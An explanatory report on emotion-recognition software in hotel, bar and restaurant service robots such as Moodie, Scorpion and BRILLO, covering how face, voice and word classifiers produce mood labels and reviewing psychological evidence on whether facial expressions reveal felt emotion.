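# Emotion recognition by service robots in hotels, bars and restaurants: accuracy, consent and the use of mood data

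## Which robots read guests' moods, and what for

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion or mood to a person based on their face, voice, words or body. A few makers of service robots, which pour drinks, carry parcels or greet people in hotels, bars and restaurants, have built this software into their products or announced plans to. They hope a robot that can tell a tired guest from a cheerful one will choose a drink, remark or gesture that suits the guest's mood.

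The best-known example is Mixmaster Moodie, a cocktail robot that the South Korean company Doosan Robotics showed in 2024 at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas, in January and later at Automate, an automation fair in Chicago. The guest stands in front of a screen, according to Science Times' *Robotic Mixmaster Moodie Serves Cocktails Based on One's Mood* (2024). A camera captures the faces of up to four people, according to Control Engineering's *Automate 2024 Demo*, and software assigns the customer one of seven emotions: neutral, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted or surprised. The kiosk recommends a cocktail to match the emotion and adjusts the lights and music, as Scripps News' *These robots can make you coffee, cocktails, you name it* (2024) reported from Las Vegas. One robot arm then pours and shakes the drink, and another garnishes it and hands it over.

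Doosan wrote in its CES press release that the recommendation is based on "visual and audio cues", but Control Engineering and Scripps News describe only the analysis of faces, so it is uncertain what part, if any, sound played. Four friends can each have a different drink, but they share one set of lights, and Control Engineering does not explain how the kiosk sets them when the friends' expressions differ.

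### Emotion, mood and expression

The camera records expressions, meaning what an onlooker can see or hear, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice. It does not record the "feeling" Ryu spoke of, the mood the robot's name suggests or the emotion the software outputs.

In psychology, an emotion is ordinarily a fairly brief response to something in particular, such as anger at a lost booking. A mood lasts longer, perhaps for hours or days, and need not be about anything. A brief camera reading is therefore a slightly odd way to detect a mood. Sellers of these robots use the two words more or less interchangeably.

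Felt emotion is what a person reports feeling, and perceived emotion is what observers think the person feels. Suppose a woman sits down at a hotel bar after a twelve-hour flight, with a slack face and the corners of her mouth turned down. She would say she is content to have arrived, but the couple at the next table would call her sad. A robot that labels her "sad" is right only if the couple's opinion is the standard. Yet a drink chosen for "your feeling" is presumably meant to suit the feeling she has.

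Researchers often describe a person's state with two scales instead of seven labels. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. A furious guest at the front desk is low on valence and high on arousal, and a guest dozing happily by the pool is the reverse. The scales describe the woman at the bar rather better than the labels, because they have a place for tiredness (very low arousal, valence near the middle), which isn't on Moodie's list. Neither are boredom, nervousness before a date, or mild drunkenness, which are surely more common in bars than disgust or fear. However, the scales put anger and fear close together, because both are unpleasant and agitated. A good bartender would treat an angry customer and a frightened one quite differently.

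### Sensing, inferring, acting

A mood-reading robot works in a loop of sensing, inference and action, whatever terms its maker uses. First, a camera or microphone records a signal from the guest. Next, a classifier, a program that scores each possible label, outputs one label, normally the one with the highest score. A rule or a language model then turns that label into a drink, a sentence, a gesture or a change of lighting. The sensors pick up the guest's response, and the loop repeats.

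The classifier scores each mood label against the signal, and the robot's software uses the label with the highest score to choose an action. If the software labels a face "sad", that label is the only information about the face used to pick a drink, unless the designer passes along more separately.

Each step can fail independently. Dim bar light can spoil the signal, the classifier can mislabel a clear picture, and a robot with the right label can still respond badly, for example by offering a strong drink to a sad customer. A satisfied customer is weak evidence that the classifier worked, because most people who ask for a cocktail will enjoy most competent cocktails, whatever mood the software assigned them. Moodie's sequence, as Control Engineering describes it, ends when the guest has the drink, without any check on whether the label or the drink was right, so the robot gets no feedback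 that would reveal its mistakes.

### Products, plans and experiments

Moodie began as a trade-fair demonstration, but a very similar robot reached a shop. Doosan Robotics (2025) announced that on 15 January 2025 it had supplied a cocktail robot to Lotte Duty Free at Gimpo International Airport in Seoul. The robot's cameras and sensors analyse facial expressions, its software sorts them into seven emotions (with "unpleasantness" where Moodie has disgust), and its two arms make one of 19 cocktails. Doosan Robotics did not call this machine Moodie. The announcement does not show how many travellers used the robot or whether it was still in use in late 2026. The company's undated product page, *Beverage & Dessert*, still lists Moodie among the applications of its drinks robots, next to several that were events, such as a food and wine festival on the island of Jeju and a beer brand's pop-up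 store.

Doosan Robotics described several other machines in the Gimpo announcement, but mentioned emotion only in connection with the cocktails. One of the others pours a 14-ounce beer in about 43 seconds at Incheon airport. Others fry school lunches, about 860 servings in under two hours, or cook noodles at 40 to 50 bowls an hour. A barista robot was on trial in six coffee shops.

Scorpion, a single-armed robot bartender that the Nevada company Richtech Robotics unveiled in October 2024, is a commercial product. Its sales page, *Drink service that creates a buzz*, offers it for purchase or rent and describes a camera that interprets "gestures and facial expressions" and AI that "considers your preferences and mood" when selecting drinks. Yellig (2024) reported in *Robot Manufacturer Introduces AI-Powered Bartender* that Richtech had signed an agreement with the owner of a New York wine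 shop to sell at least 500 Scorpions over five years. That figure is a distributor's sales target and doesn't show that 500 bars wanted one. The sales page omits the number of installations, the moods the software can output, and how much weight mood has against stated preference. The last omission matters most because a robot that asks customers what they like and also looks at their faces may get nearly all its good recommendations from their answers.

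Yanu, an Estonian maker of a fully automated bar, planned to add emotion recognition. Its founder, Alan Adojaan, told Bove (2022), in *The labor shortage is bringing Blade Runner to bartending*, that the company was "teaming up with an A.I. company that can create emotion recognition". Yanu was then in its pilot phase and had letters of intent for at least ten pilots, with full production due in 2023. There is little public trace of the emotion feature since, so it seems safest to treat it as only a plan.

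Academic researchers have built mood-reading robots to study rather than sell, including BRILLO, a robot bartender in Naples, and the Robo-Barista, a coffee server in Edinburgh.

### What hospitality robots mostly did in 2026

Nobody appears to publish a count of mood-reading robots in hotels and bars, but the examples above suggest there are few. Robots that do not read moods are common. Yunji Technology of Beijing, probably the most visible supplier of hotel delivery robots, had machines in over 34,000 hotels, according to *Robotics innovator accelerates international ambition*, an article from Hong Kong's trade promotion body, HKTDC. A promotional article, *学术权威与因果推断* (July 2026), puts the cumulative total above 40,000. HKTDC lists the robots' routine work as room deliveries, greeting guests, selling snacks and cleaning floors.

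*数智新生活｜随叫随到，机器人给我“一个世纪的好心情”* (刘 and 边, 2026) describes a night that two reporters for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua spent with hotel robots in Chengdu. One robot delivered a parcel to a room at the Jinjiang Hotel, told the reporter, in translation, "you are the most adorable person I have met in the whole universe", and left with a wish for a century of good mood. At another hotel, a robot guided guests to their rooms and asked in the lift whether it had squeezed anyone. One guest called the experience carefree and fun. These lines are written for everybody, and the article describes no step in which the robot works out how the guest is feeling. The robots seemed no less charming without one. Scripting a robot to be pleasant is the simplest alternative to emotion recognition, and it avoids the risk of misreading a guest's mood.

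The other robots that made news in 2026 fit the same pattern. Over the National Day holiday in October, robots poured tea, played table tennis and gave guided tours at a theme park in Guangdong, and others served coffee and ice cream elsewhere, according to China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026). The robot maker Pudu announced a hotel for 2027 in which robots would do virtually every job. *China Plans First Fully Robot-Operated Hotel Powered by AI and Robotics* (Mira and Naomi, 2026) lists check-in, room service, cleaning, luggage and guest support. In April the Italian company Makr Shakr introduced Robi, a humanoid bartender, and Globetrender's *Makr Shakr's Robi humanoid bartender delivers live service* (2026) stresses timing, interaction and adaptability.

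One exception is Yunji's voice system, which has no robot body and answers the hotel telephone. *酒店机器人的「价值拐点」，真的来了* (2026), a column in the trade outlet 闻旅 that draws on a book by the digitalisation specialist 张兴国, describes the system as already working. It reportedly detects which guest has waited five minutes for a reply and whose tone on the phone has turned to complaint, and steps in before the guest writes a bad review. The column is promotional and gives no figures on how often the system identifies tone correctly. *双节完成近2000万次服务任务，酒店该重新算“机器人+AI”这笔账了*, published by DoNews, reports that Yunji's robots and software handled 2.026 million AI voice calls over the autumn holidays of 2026, more than double the year before. About a tenth of those calls, some 200,000, were complaints. If emotion recognition becomes common in hotels, it may well do so over the telephone, where guests see no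 camera or robot.

### Why operators are interested

Makers most readily cite staff shortages as the reason for their robots. Bove noted that almost a million American hotel and restaurant workers, nearly 7% of the sector, quit in November 2021, and Adojaan said of bar work that "nobody wants to do the job anymore". The head concierge of the Jinjiang Hotel estimated to the Xinhua reporters that one robot saves about two members of staff. Elsewhere the saving is smaller than it seems, as the Guangdong theme park at first needed about one employee for every three robots. A staff shortage is a reason to buy a robot that reads faces, rather than one that just carries towels, only if the missing bartender's job included noticing customers' moods. This is more or less what Adojaan had in mind when he said that the AI gave his bar a "human side and soul".

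The other hopes are higher spending and repeat custom. Here operators often come across figures from a Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) report, *Service Robots in Hotels: Usage Intensity and Heterogeneous Effects on Performance*. It matched robots' monthly task counts with the business results of 357 Chinese hotels between August 2024 and May 2025, 3,187 hotel-months in all. For every additional 1,000 robot tasks, 闻旅 reports, occupancy rose by 4.007%, the average room rate by 4.57% (about 19 yuan a night) and revenue per available room by 9.63% (about 31 yuan). An earlier PolyU release, *Service robots revitalize GBA's hotel industry* (Zhou, 2025), reported a rise in occupancy of about 3.2% per 1,000 tasks, from a study of 451 hotels.

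There are reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. A fuller hotel has more guests, who order more deliveries, so task counts would rise with occupancy even if no one chose a hotel for its robots. The promotional article credits the researchers with methods for separating cause from coincidence, but neither it nor 闻旅 explains how those methods deal with this problem. Yunji, the research partner, also sells the robots. PolyU (2026) describes a joint research laboratory with the company, and in March 2026 it still listed the laboratory's industry white paper as forthcoming. Most importantly, the figures count robot tasks, which are mostly deliveries. Even if accurate, they are evidence for delivery robots and don't estimate what a hotel would gain if the robot also read guests' faces.

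The evidence on repeat custom has a similar gap. According to the promotional article, 86% of the comments on robots in a set of 234,000 guest reviews expressed a wish to book again, but guests who mention a robot are probably the ones it delighted. PolyU's survey of more than 2,300 people in 55 countries, reported by Zhou, found that first-time users enjoy the novelty, while frequent travellers regard robot service as a basic necessity. A mood-reading cocktail machine at a trade fair presumably owes much of its appeal to novelty, which wears off.

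One argument for robots that read guests' moods does not depend on novelty. 闻旅 opens with a friend's remark that a truly luxurious hotel doesn't use robots for deliveries, because luxury means warmth. The column replies that warmth requires both somebody being there and somebody understanding, and that hoteliers have treated the two as one only because, until now, only people could understand. A vice-president of Yunji made a related point to Zhou, saying that hotels can build "emotional bonds" with guests by remembering their preferences. If guests value understanding, a machine that provided it would be worth paying for, perhaps most of all in cheaper hotels that cannot afford many staff. But a hotel executive at the property firm JLL told Zhou that luxury hotels still deploy relatively few robots, since their older guests prefer human interaction. A better emotion classifier would help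 with these guests only if they prefer people for their understanding, and they may simply want a person there.

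## How a robot turns a face and a voice into a mood label

BRILLO, a research robot bartender from Naples, is a good example because the university team that built it has published which software does each job. It has a panoramic camera under its head and a microphone array on either side. In *BRILLO*, Rossi, Rossi and colleagues describe how the robot separately reads each customer's face, the sound of their voice and their words, then merges the three readings before it chooses what to say.

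### From a face to a set of scores

The software first has to find a face and follow it from frame to frame, so that it doesn't mix up two people at the counter. BRILLO reads expressions with a commercial product, Affectiva. Rossi and colleagues do not name the version, but Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022) describe Affectiva's toolkit in *AFFDEX 2.0*. One neural network draws a box around each face. Another finds the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin, and the software uses these points to estimate which way the head is facing. It then straightens the face and scales it to a fixed size, so that it can compare a man leaning over the bar with a woman sitting two metres back. Correcting the lighting would also be useful in most bars, and some systems do this at the same stage, according to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Georgiou,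 Psiris and colleagues (2026).

Next, the software measures muscle movements. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen catalogued the visible movements of the face as "action units", each produced by one or more muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 12 pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile, and 15 pulls them down. The catalogue describes movements without naming emotions. AFFDEX scores 20 of these units. Bishay and colleagues trained the detector on about 41,000 videos of people watching advertisements, in which trained coders had marked the movements. People watching an advert mostly look at the screen and keep quiet, while customers at a bar talk, drink and turn to their friends, so the training videos are a fairly easy case compared with what a robot would record there.

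The software then computes each emotion as a weighted sum of the action units. A lowered brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips add to the anger score, while a raised brow or a smile subtracts from it. If none of the seven emotions (anger, contempt, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) is active, the output is neutral. Bishay and colleagues derived the weights from a system by Friesen and Ekman that links movements to emotions. The network therefore learns from video to recognise a lowered brow, but not to recognise anger. If the link between movement and emotion is wrong for some customers, better cameras and more training videos will not correct it.

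A tired traveller at a hotel bar may have a downturned mouth even though no muscle is pulling her lips. A detector that works from pictures could easily score action unit 15 as active, which would raise her anger score a little and lower her valence.

Other products, such as Noldus's FaceReader, classify expressions directly from the pixels without first identifying muscle movements. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit in which one network outputs probabilities for seven expressions, probabilities for 16 action units, and values for valence and arousal. An auditor investigating a complaint can trace AFFDEX's label "angry" back to a lowered brow and check the picture, but direct classification gives only a probability, which the auditor can at best compare with any action units the toolkit reports alongside it.

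### From scores to one label

A camera running at 30 frames a second gives the software 30 sets of scores a second, and they jump about. The usual remedy is to average them. Here are three frames from a simple classifier with three labels, whose scores in each frame add up to 1:

| | Neutral | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Frame 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Frame 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
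| Average | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Frame 1 alone would give "neutral". Averaging the frames gives "sad", which has the highest mean score, (0.40 + 0.55 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.48. If the scores are accurate probabilities, which is a large assumption, there is a 52% chance that the customer does not look sad, but the robot will still proceed with "sad". With more labels, the highest score can be even lower, such as 0.15 with seven labels.

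Suppose the designer sets the software to output a label only if its average reaches a threshold of 0.6. The customer in the example then gets no label, and none of the three frames would have passed on its own. The designer can program the robot either to treat the customer as neutral, which is still a guess about the customer's face, or to record that it has no reading and behave as it would with the camera off. The second option seems to me a better description of what the software has established, but the two are easy to confuse in a log file. With a threshold, the robot will also pass over some customers who do look sad.

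Averaging reduces only random errors. Bishay and colleagues tuned each of their action-unit detectors to raise a false alarm 2% of the time. If the 20 detectors erred independently, about a third of all frames would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Averaging over a few seconds would remove most of these. It doesn't remove an error caused by the shape of the customer's face, such as a mouth that naturally turns down, because that error appears in every frame. Averaging can also hide a brief, real expression. If a customer scores 0.9 for anger during one second and 0.1 for the next nine, the ten-second average is 0.18, and the robot misses the anger.

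A threshold of 0.6 does not carry over from one product to another. Affectiva scores each emotion separately, not as a share of a total, according to iMotions' *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*. Each score rises from 0 to 100 as the expression appears and intensifies, so sadness and anger can both be high at once. The choice of cut-off can also change the results a good deal. In a study summarised by iMotions, which sells Affectiva's software to researchers, replacing the traditional threshold of 50 with relative cut-offs raised the rate of "out of control" negative emotions from 2.00% to 7.25%, while positive emotions stayed at 15.63%. Two suppliers' counts of unhappy guests in a hotel may therefore differ because their cut-offs differ.

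The software can also reject poor images before scoring them. According to iMotions, AFFDEX rates the quality of each frame by its lighting and how much of the face is visible, and researchers commonly discard participants whose average falls below 75%. The company also acknowledges that the scores measure expressed emotion and don't directly measure what a person feels.

### The voice and the words

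BRILLO must pick out a customer's speech from the noise of the bar before it can analyse their voice and words. Sound reaches the microphones in an array at slightly different times depending on its direction, and software can use those differences to separate speakers and reduce noise.

BRILLO analyses the sound of the voice with *My-Voice Analysis*, a free library from Sab-AI Lab in Japan. The library counts syllables by detecting peaks in loudness with a dip on either side, and it measures pitch, pauses and the rate of speech. It grew out of a project for scoring how fluently people speak, and its own sample output gives the "mood of speech" as "Reading", which most people would call a style of speaking. Rossi and colleagues list the moods that BRILLO takes from it as neutral, calm or pacey. These labels describe arousal but not valence, so a delighted customer and a furious one who both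 talk fast could get the same label.

A newer method starts with a network that has already learned patterns of speech from many hours of unlabelled recordings. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of clips that listeners have labelled with emotions. The network can pick up cues that nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't provide separate measurements of pitch and pace that a developer could check by ear.

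To analyze what a customer says, BRILLO sends the audio to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which returns a transcript. Another Azure service labels the text positive, negative or neutral. That label may reflect the customer's opinion of a drink rather than their mood. A customer who says "I hated the last one, give me a gin and lemon" may be in a very good mood, although the sentence is negative. Sarcasm is also much harder to detect without the tone of voice.

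The robot uses the same transcript to work out the customer's intent, such as placing an order, rejecting it or asking for no more news. Intent and mood are separate outputs. Rossi and colleagues report an average F-score of 0.89 for intent, where 1 is perfect. They also report 94% accuracy for "engagement", meaning whether a person is attending to the robot, based on body posture in an existing set of videos. Neither figure shows how accurately the robot recognises mood.

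### Combining the readings

Designers commonly combine a face, a voice and a transcript in one of two ways. They can feed measurements from all three into one classifier, which learns how they go together, or they can classify each separately and merge the results. BRILLO merges results in what its designers call a fusion node, but they do not give the weights it uses.

The weights matter most when the readings conflict. A guest might smile politely while saying that the room was filthy. If the face scores +0.6 and the words −0.8, on a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to +1 (pleasant), equal weights give −0.1, which is close to neutral although neither reading was neutral. Weights of 0.7 for the face and 0.3 for the words give +0.18, and the robot labels the guest mildly pleased. A good receptionist would notice the conflict and attend to the complaint.

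When the face, voice and words give ambiguous results, the BRILLO robot may respond with irony or sarcasm, on the theory that irony helps people move past an awkward moment. This might work well with a group of friends at a fair, but it could go badly wrong with the guest in the filthy room.

The merged reading goes to an influence diagram, a method for choosing an action under uncertainty. It gives each possible action a value, called a utility, for each thing the customer might have meant, and weights those values by how likely each meaning is. In an invented example, the software estimates a 0.6 probability that a customer has confirmed an order and a 0.4 probability that the customer has rejected it. Making the drink is worth 10 if the customer confirmed and −20 if not, while asking the customer to repeat is worth 2 in either case. Making the drink then has an expected utility of 0.6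 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot asks again. It would start pouring only once the probability of a confirmation passed about 0.73. This threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a better basis than a round number such as 0.6.

The diagram also uses estimates of engagement from the customer's face, voice and words. Rossi and colleagues do not publish the utilities, so readers cannot work out how BRILLO's next remark would differ between a customer labelled sad and one labelled joyful.

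### Mood changes the talk and leaves the drink alone

One might expect a mood-reading bartender to mix a drink for the mood, as Moodie does. BRILLO's published rules for recommending drinks do not use mood at all:

| Customer | What the robot suggests, in order |
|---|---|
| Returning worker on a break | The customer's preferred drink; the bar's most ordered drink; ask |
| Other returning customer who rated the last drink 3 to 5 | A similar drink of the same kind; a similar drink of another kind; the bar's most ordered drink; ask |
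| Other returning customer who rated the last drink 1 or 2 | The bar's most ordered drink; ask |
| Any new customer | The bar's most ordered drink; ask |

If the customer declines a suggestion, the robot moves to the next one. "Similar" means two drinks share many ingredients, and the customer type is an optional answer at the registration kiosk. These rules have an advantage over Moodie's, because the operator can see from the customer's rating whether the last drink was a success. A new customer gets the same suggestion whether they look miserable or overjoyed.

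The robot instead uses the mood reading to guide the conversation while the drink is being prepared. It offers news from a serious or a satirical source, changes its facial expression and gestures, and clears its throat when a customer's attention drifts. Even here, it bases much of its choice on direct answers, asking whether the customer found the last news item interesting. *A ROS Architecture for Personalised HRI with a Bartender Social Robot* (Rossi, Di Maro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier design paper, also describes how the robot stops entertaining a customer who seems uninterested.

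### The Maker Faire trial

Rossi and colleagues tested BRILLO at Maker Faire, a technology fair in Rome, and collected responses from 116 people. Some ordered from the robot and talked with it in pairs, while others watched. After the researchers removed incomplete questionnaires, the main survey of user experience included 61 people who had talked with the robot and 49 who had watched.

The conversations lasted 3.76 minutes on average. The robot misread the customer's intent about 0.76 times per conversation and asked for a repetition about 1.1 times, often because the crowd was distracting or the customer spoke too quietly. A cocktail took 67 seconds and a smoothie nearly three minutes. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the robot 1.46 for novelty and 1.39 for attractiveness, but only 0.70 for efficiency, which counts as neutral. On a five-point scale, trust and the intention to use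 such a robot both averaged 2.47. The people who talked to BRILLO reported more anxiety than those who watched. Rossi and colleagues suspect that limits on drinking what the robot had made lowered trust, and they expect people to be more inclined to use it once they have known it longer.

They conclude that the system performed very well, which is fair, if generous, for pouring drinks and holding a short conversation in a crowd. But the trial did not test the emotion recognition. Nobody asked the customers how they felt at the moment the software labelled them, and no observers labelled the same faces, so there was nothing to check the labels against. The trial also had no version of BRILLO with the emotion software switched off. Participants gave the robot 3.71 out of 5 for adaptability, but a robot that asks what you like and remembers the answer would seem adaptable even without emotion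 recognition.

A trial can easily count the times a robot misunderstands what a customer wants and overlook the times it misreads their mood. Customers object when the robot gets an order wrong, but a contented customer whom it labels sad never finds out, and the only sign of the error is a slightly odd remark from the robot.

### Replacing the chain with one general model

BRILLO's chain has many parts from several suppliers. A general multimodal model, which accepts images, sound and text together and answers in ordinary language, can now replace much of it. Models combining vision and language first appeared in Georgiou and colleagues' survey in 2023 and accounted for 22.2% of its studies from 2025 and 2026. The survey favours prominent research papers, so this figure reflects researchers' interest and doesn't show what robots in bars are running.

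A designer could give the model a short clip of a guest and ask how the guest seems and what the robot should say. This single step would replace the separate transcription, sentiment analysis, fusion weights and choice of remark. The designer would probably still keep a small face detector on the robot to tell when somebody has arrived and avoid sending the model clips of an empty room.

General models make development cheaper, because nobody has to collect labelled faces or combine several products, but the robot may well cost more to run. Zeng and colleagues' network has about 102 million parameters and processes a face in 4.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, and Bishay and colleagues' toolkit handles about 62 frames a second on a laptop. General models are usually far larger and run in a data centre, so each reading takes longer, adds to the bill and sends the guest's image outside the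 building. It would make sense for a robot to query such a model once or twice in a conversation instead of 30 times a second.

A general model can also explain its answer in words, for example that a guest looks tired because her eyes are half closed and she has a suitcase beside her. This is more helpful to a manager than an anger score of 0.48. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. AFFDEX's weighted sum is crude, but an auditor can recalculate it.

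A general model isn't limited to the fixed list of seven emotions, so it can answer "tired" or "nervous". It can also use the setting and the conversation, so it would have a better chance with the guest who smiles while complaining. But it can make new mistakes, because it may also use a person's clothes, age or accent, or the glass in their hand. Its answer can vary with the wording of the request, and any confidence figure it writes is also generated text, so a threshold of 0.6 may not mean what it meant for a classifier. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer one, the robot's mistakes can change overnight, even if the hotel has changed nothing.

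## Whether a face or a voice shows what a guest feels

A supplier that advertises 90% accuracy may mean that its software agrees with trained observers about a guest's facial movements, but a hotelier will probably think it is right about the guest's feelings 90% of the time. Suppose a robot at the front desk detects 90% of scowls, and angry guests scowl a quarter of the time, which is close to what psychologists have found. The robot will detect about 22 of every 100 angry guests (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225). Even a perfect scowl detector would detect only 25, because the other 75 don't scowl.

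### Four tests for an expression

Most emotion software treats a scowl as a sign of anger and a smile as a sign of happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines that assumption for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The team, led by psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They set four tests that a facial movement must pass before anyone can infer a feeling from it. The table gives their conclusions for spontaneous facial movements in adults in industrialised countries, the case closest to a hotel guest.

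| Test | What it asks about a scowl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often do angry people scowl? | Weak |
| Specificity | How rarely do people scowl when they are not angry? | Unknown, because most studies don't report it |
| Generalisability | Do the answers hold in other studies, settings and cultures? | Limited, with no studies of spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies |
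| Validity | Is there good evidence, apart from the face, that the person is angry? | Almost never addressed |

Most experiments test only whether angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, and a link can meet that standard but still be too weak to use. Barrett and colleagues therefore graded the evidence using bands that earlier researchers had proposed: 70% to 90% is strong, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak.

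The usefulness of a robot that infers anger from scowls depends heavily on their specificity, meaning how rarely guests who are not angry scowl, and few researchers have measured this. Suppose 400 guests pass through a lobby in an evening, 20 of them are angry, and a quarter of the angry guests scowl, which makes 5. If 5% of the other 380 also scowl for other reasons, they add 19 more, and only about a fifth of the scowling guests are angry. If only 1% of the others scowl, they add about 4, and more than half of the scowling guests are angry.

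Validity is the hardest test because no instrument detects anger. An angry person's skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same. Brain activity patterns that distinguish emotions in one study fail to reappear in the next. Researchers therefore mostly ask people how they feel, although some people struggle to put feelings into words. Asking is probably still the best standard available in a bar, because a tired traveller who says she is content is in a better position to know than anyone watching her.

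### How often faces match feelings

People scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science. They may instead cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the studies that compared people's emotions with their faces. On average, the complete predicted expression appeared in 13% of emotional episodes, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. Barrett and colleagues took their main averages from earlier versions of this analysis, so the two publications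 are not independent evidence.

Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, produced the smile with raised cheeks that psychologists long treated as the sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone. In an experiment described in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, people watched the axe scene from *The Shining*. None of the 11 who reported surprise showed the predicted face, and only one of the 14 who reported disgust did. Both of the people who reported fear showed the predicted face, but two people are too few to establish that fear reliably produces it.

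*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined how people who portray emotions for a living use their faces. It used 604 photographs of 155 actors playing written scenes, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Online volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scene would provoke, without seeing the photographs, and three trained coders recorded the movements in each face. The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and half of their scowls were in scenes that were not about anger. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached a moderate level of both reliability and specificity.

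The study used posed still photographs from North America, and Barrett was one of the researchers, so it is best read as support from a known critic. It does counter the objection that laboratory emotions are too mild to move the face, because the predicted expressions were no more common in the most intense scenes and were less distinctive there. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenes, about a fifth. The proportion of angry guests in most hotel bars is much lower, so fewer of the scowls there would mean anger.

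The volunteers relied more on the scene than on the expression. When they saw a face together with its scene, their ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. A hotel's computer may show that a guest has waited forty minutes for a room, and that is likely to be a better guide to annoyance than the guest's expression.

### The case for basic emotions

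Ekman, who co-authored the catalogue of action units, did most to develop basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions evolved along with typical facial expressions that signal them to other people. Its defenders accept that an angry person may not scowl. Dacher Keltner, a leading defender, and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. In their view, each expression varies around a core. People also follow display rules, their culture's conventions about which feelings to show and to whom. A guest who smiles while complaining may be hiding an angry expression out of politeness.

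Studies of posed expressions support the theory that each emotion has a characteristic face. Ekman read short stories to Fore people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West, and asked them to show the face they would make. American students then watched videotapes of nine of the Fore and chose from six emotion words. They picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, where guessing would give about 17%. Their results for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably above chance. When college students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed expressions, their faces also had much in common, especially for anger, fear and surprise. But posing shows what people believe an angry face looks like, and spontaneous faces match the theory's predictions much less often.

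*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Keltner, Alan Cowen and colleagues, examined online videos instead of posed expressions. The study used neural networks to analyse about 6 million videos from 144 countries, measuring 16 types of facial expression and the contexts in which they appeared, such as weddings or sporting events. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. Such agreement would be hard to explain if faces moved arbitrarily or if each culture had invented its own expressions.

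Nobody asked the people in those videos how they felt. If smiles are common at weddings in both Brazil and Japan, the two countries share a link between smiling and weddings, but a particular bridesmaid may be smiling while she feels miserable. A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, compared facial reactions with viewers' own reports of what they felt. It covers 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Viewers' facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of feeling, a much richer set than the usual six or seven emotions. The study also reports "massive individual differences" in experience. Its results are useful to a company that tests an advertisement on thousands of viewers and needs only the average reaction.

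Some evidence counts against universality. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, although the theory links it to fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. Both findings concern how people read faces, so they don't show how these people's own faces move when they are afraid.

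Defenders of the theory also interpret the pooled results differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that their results show a robust link, as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It adds that the link would have looked stronger if they had included studies of amusement and studies that follow the same person through several emotions.

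Both sides can be right about a correlation of 0.30, which is large for social psychology, where many small influences act at once, but small for judging one guest. It supports the theory that emotions affect faces. However, if feelings and expressions both follow bell curves, then of any two guests, the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The point about following the same person may be the most useful one for a bar, because a bartender who knows a regular's ordinary face can notice a change in it. A robot could do this only by keeping a record of the regular's face. van Heijst and Kret (2025) argue that basic emotion theory and Barrett's rival theory, in which people construct emotions from experience and culture, address different questions and can complement each other. For a hotelier, the dispute over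 where expressions come from matters less than how accurately they show what a guest feels.

### What the voice adds

A person who is excited, frightened or furious breathes harder and tenses the muscles around the voice box, which usually makes the voice louder, higher and faster. Tiredness and gloom tend to have the opposite effect. Because arousal has a fairly direct physical effect on the voice, a robot has a reasonable chance of telling an agitated guest from a calm one.

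Valence is harder to judge from a voice, since joy and rage can raise pitch and loudness in much the same way. People do hear it, though, and by 14 months infants choose what to touch according to whether a caregiver's tone is positive or negative. Barrett and colleagues note that the tone influences them more than the caregiver's face or words. Some of the information probably lies in qualities such as harshness and the rise and fall of a phrase, which are easier to hear in a familiar voice. Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues argued in a companion article to Barrett's review that researchers should study vocal sounds and body movements together with the face. A laugh or a groan is a better guide to valence than average pitch, although people also laugh from embarrassment.

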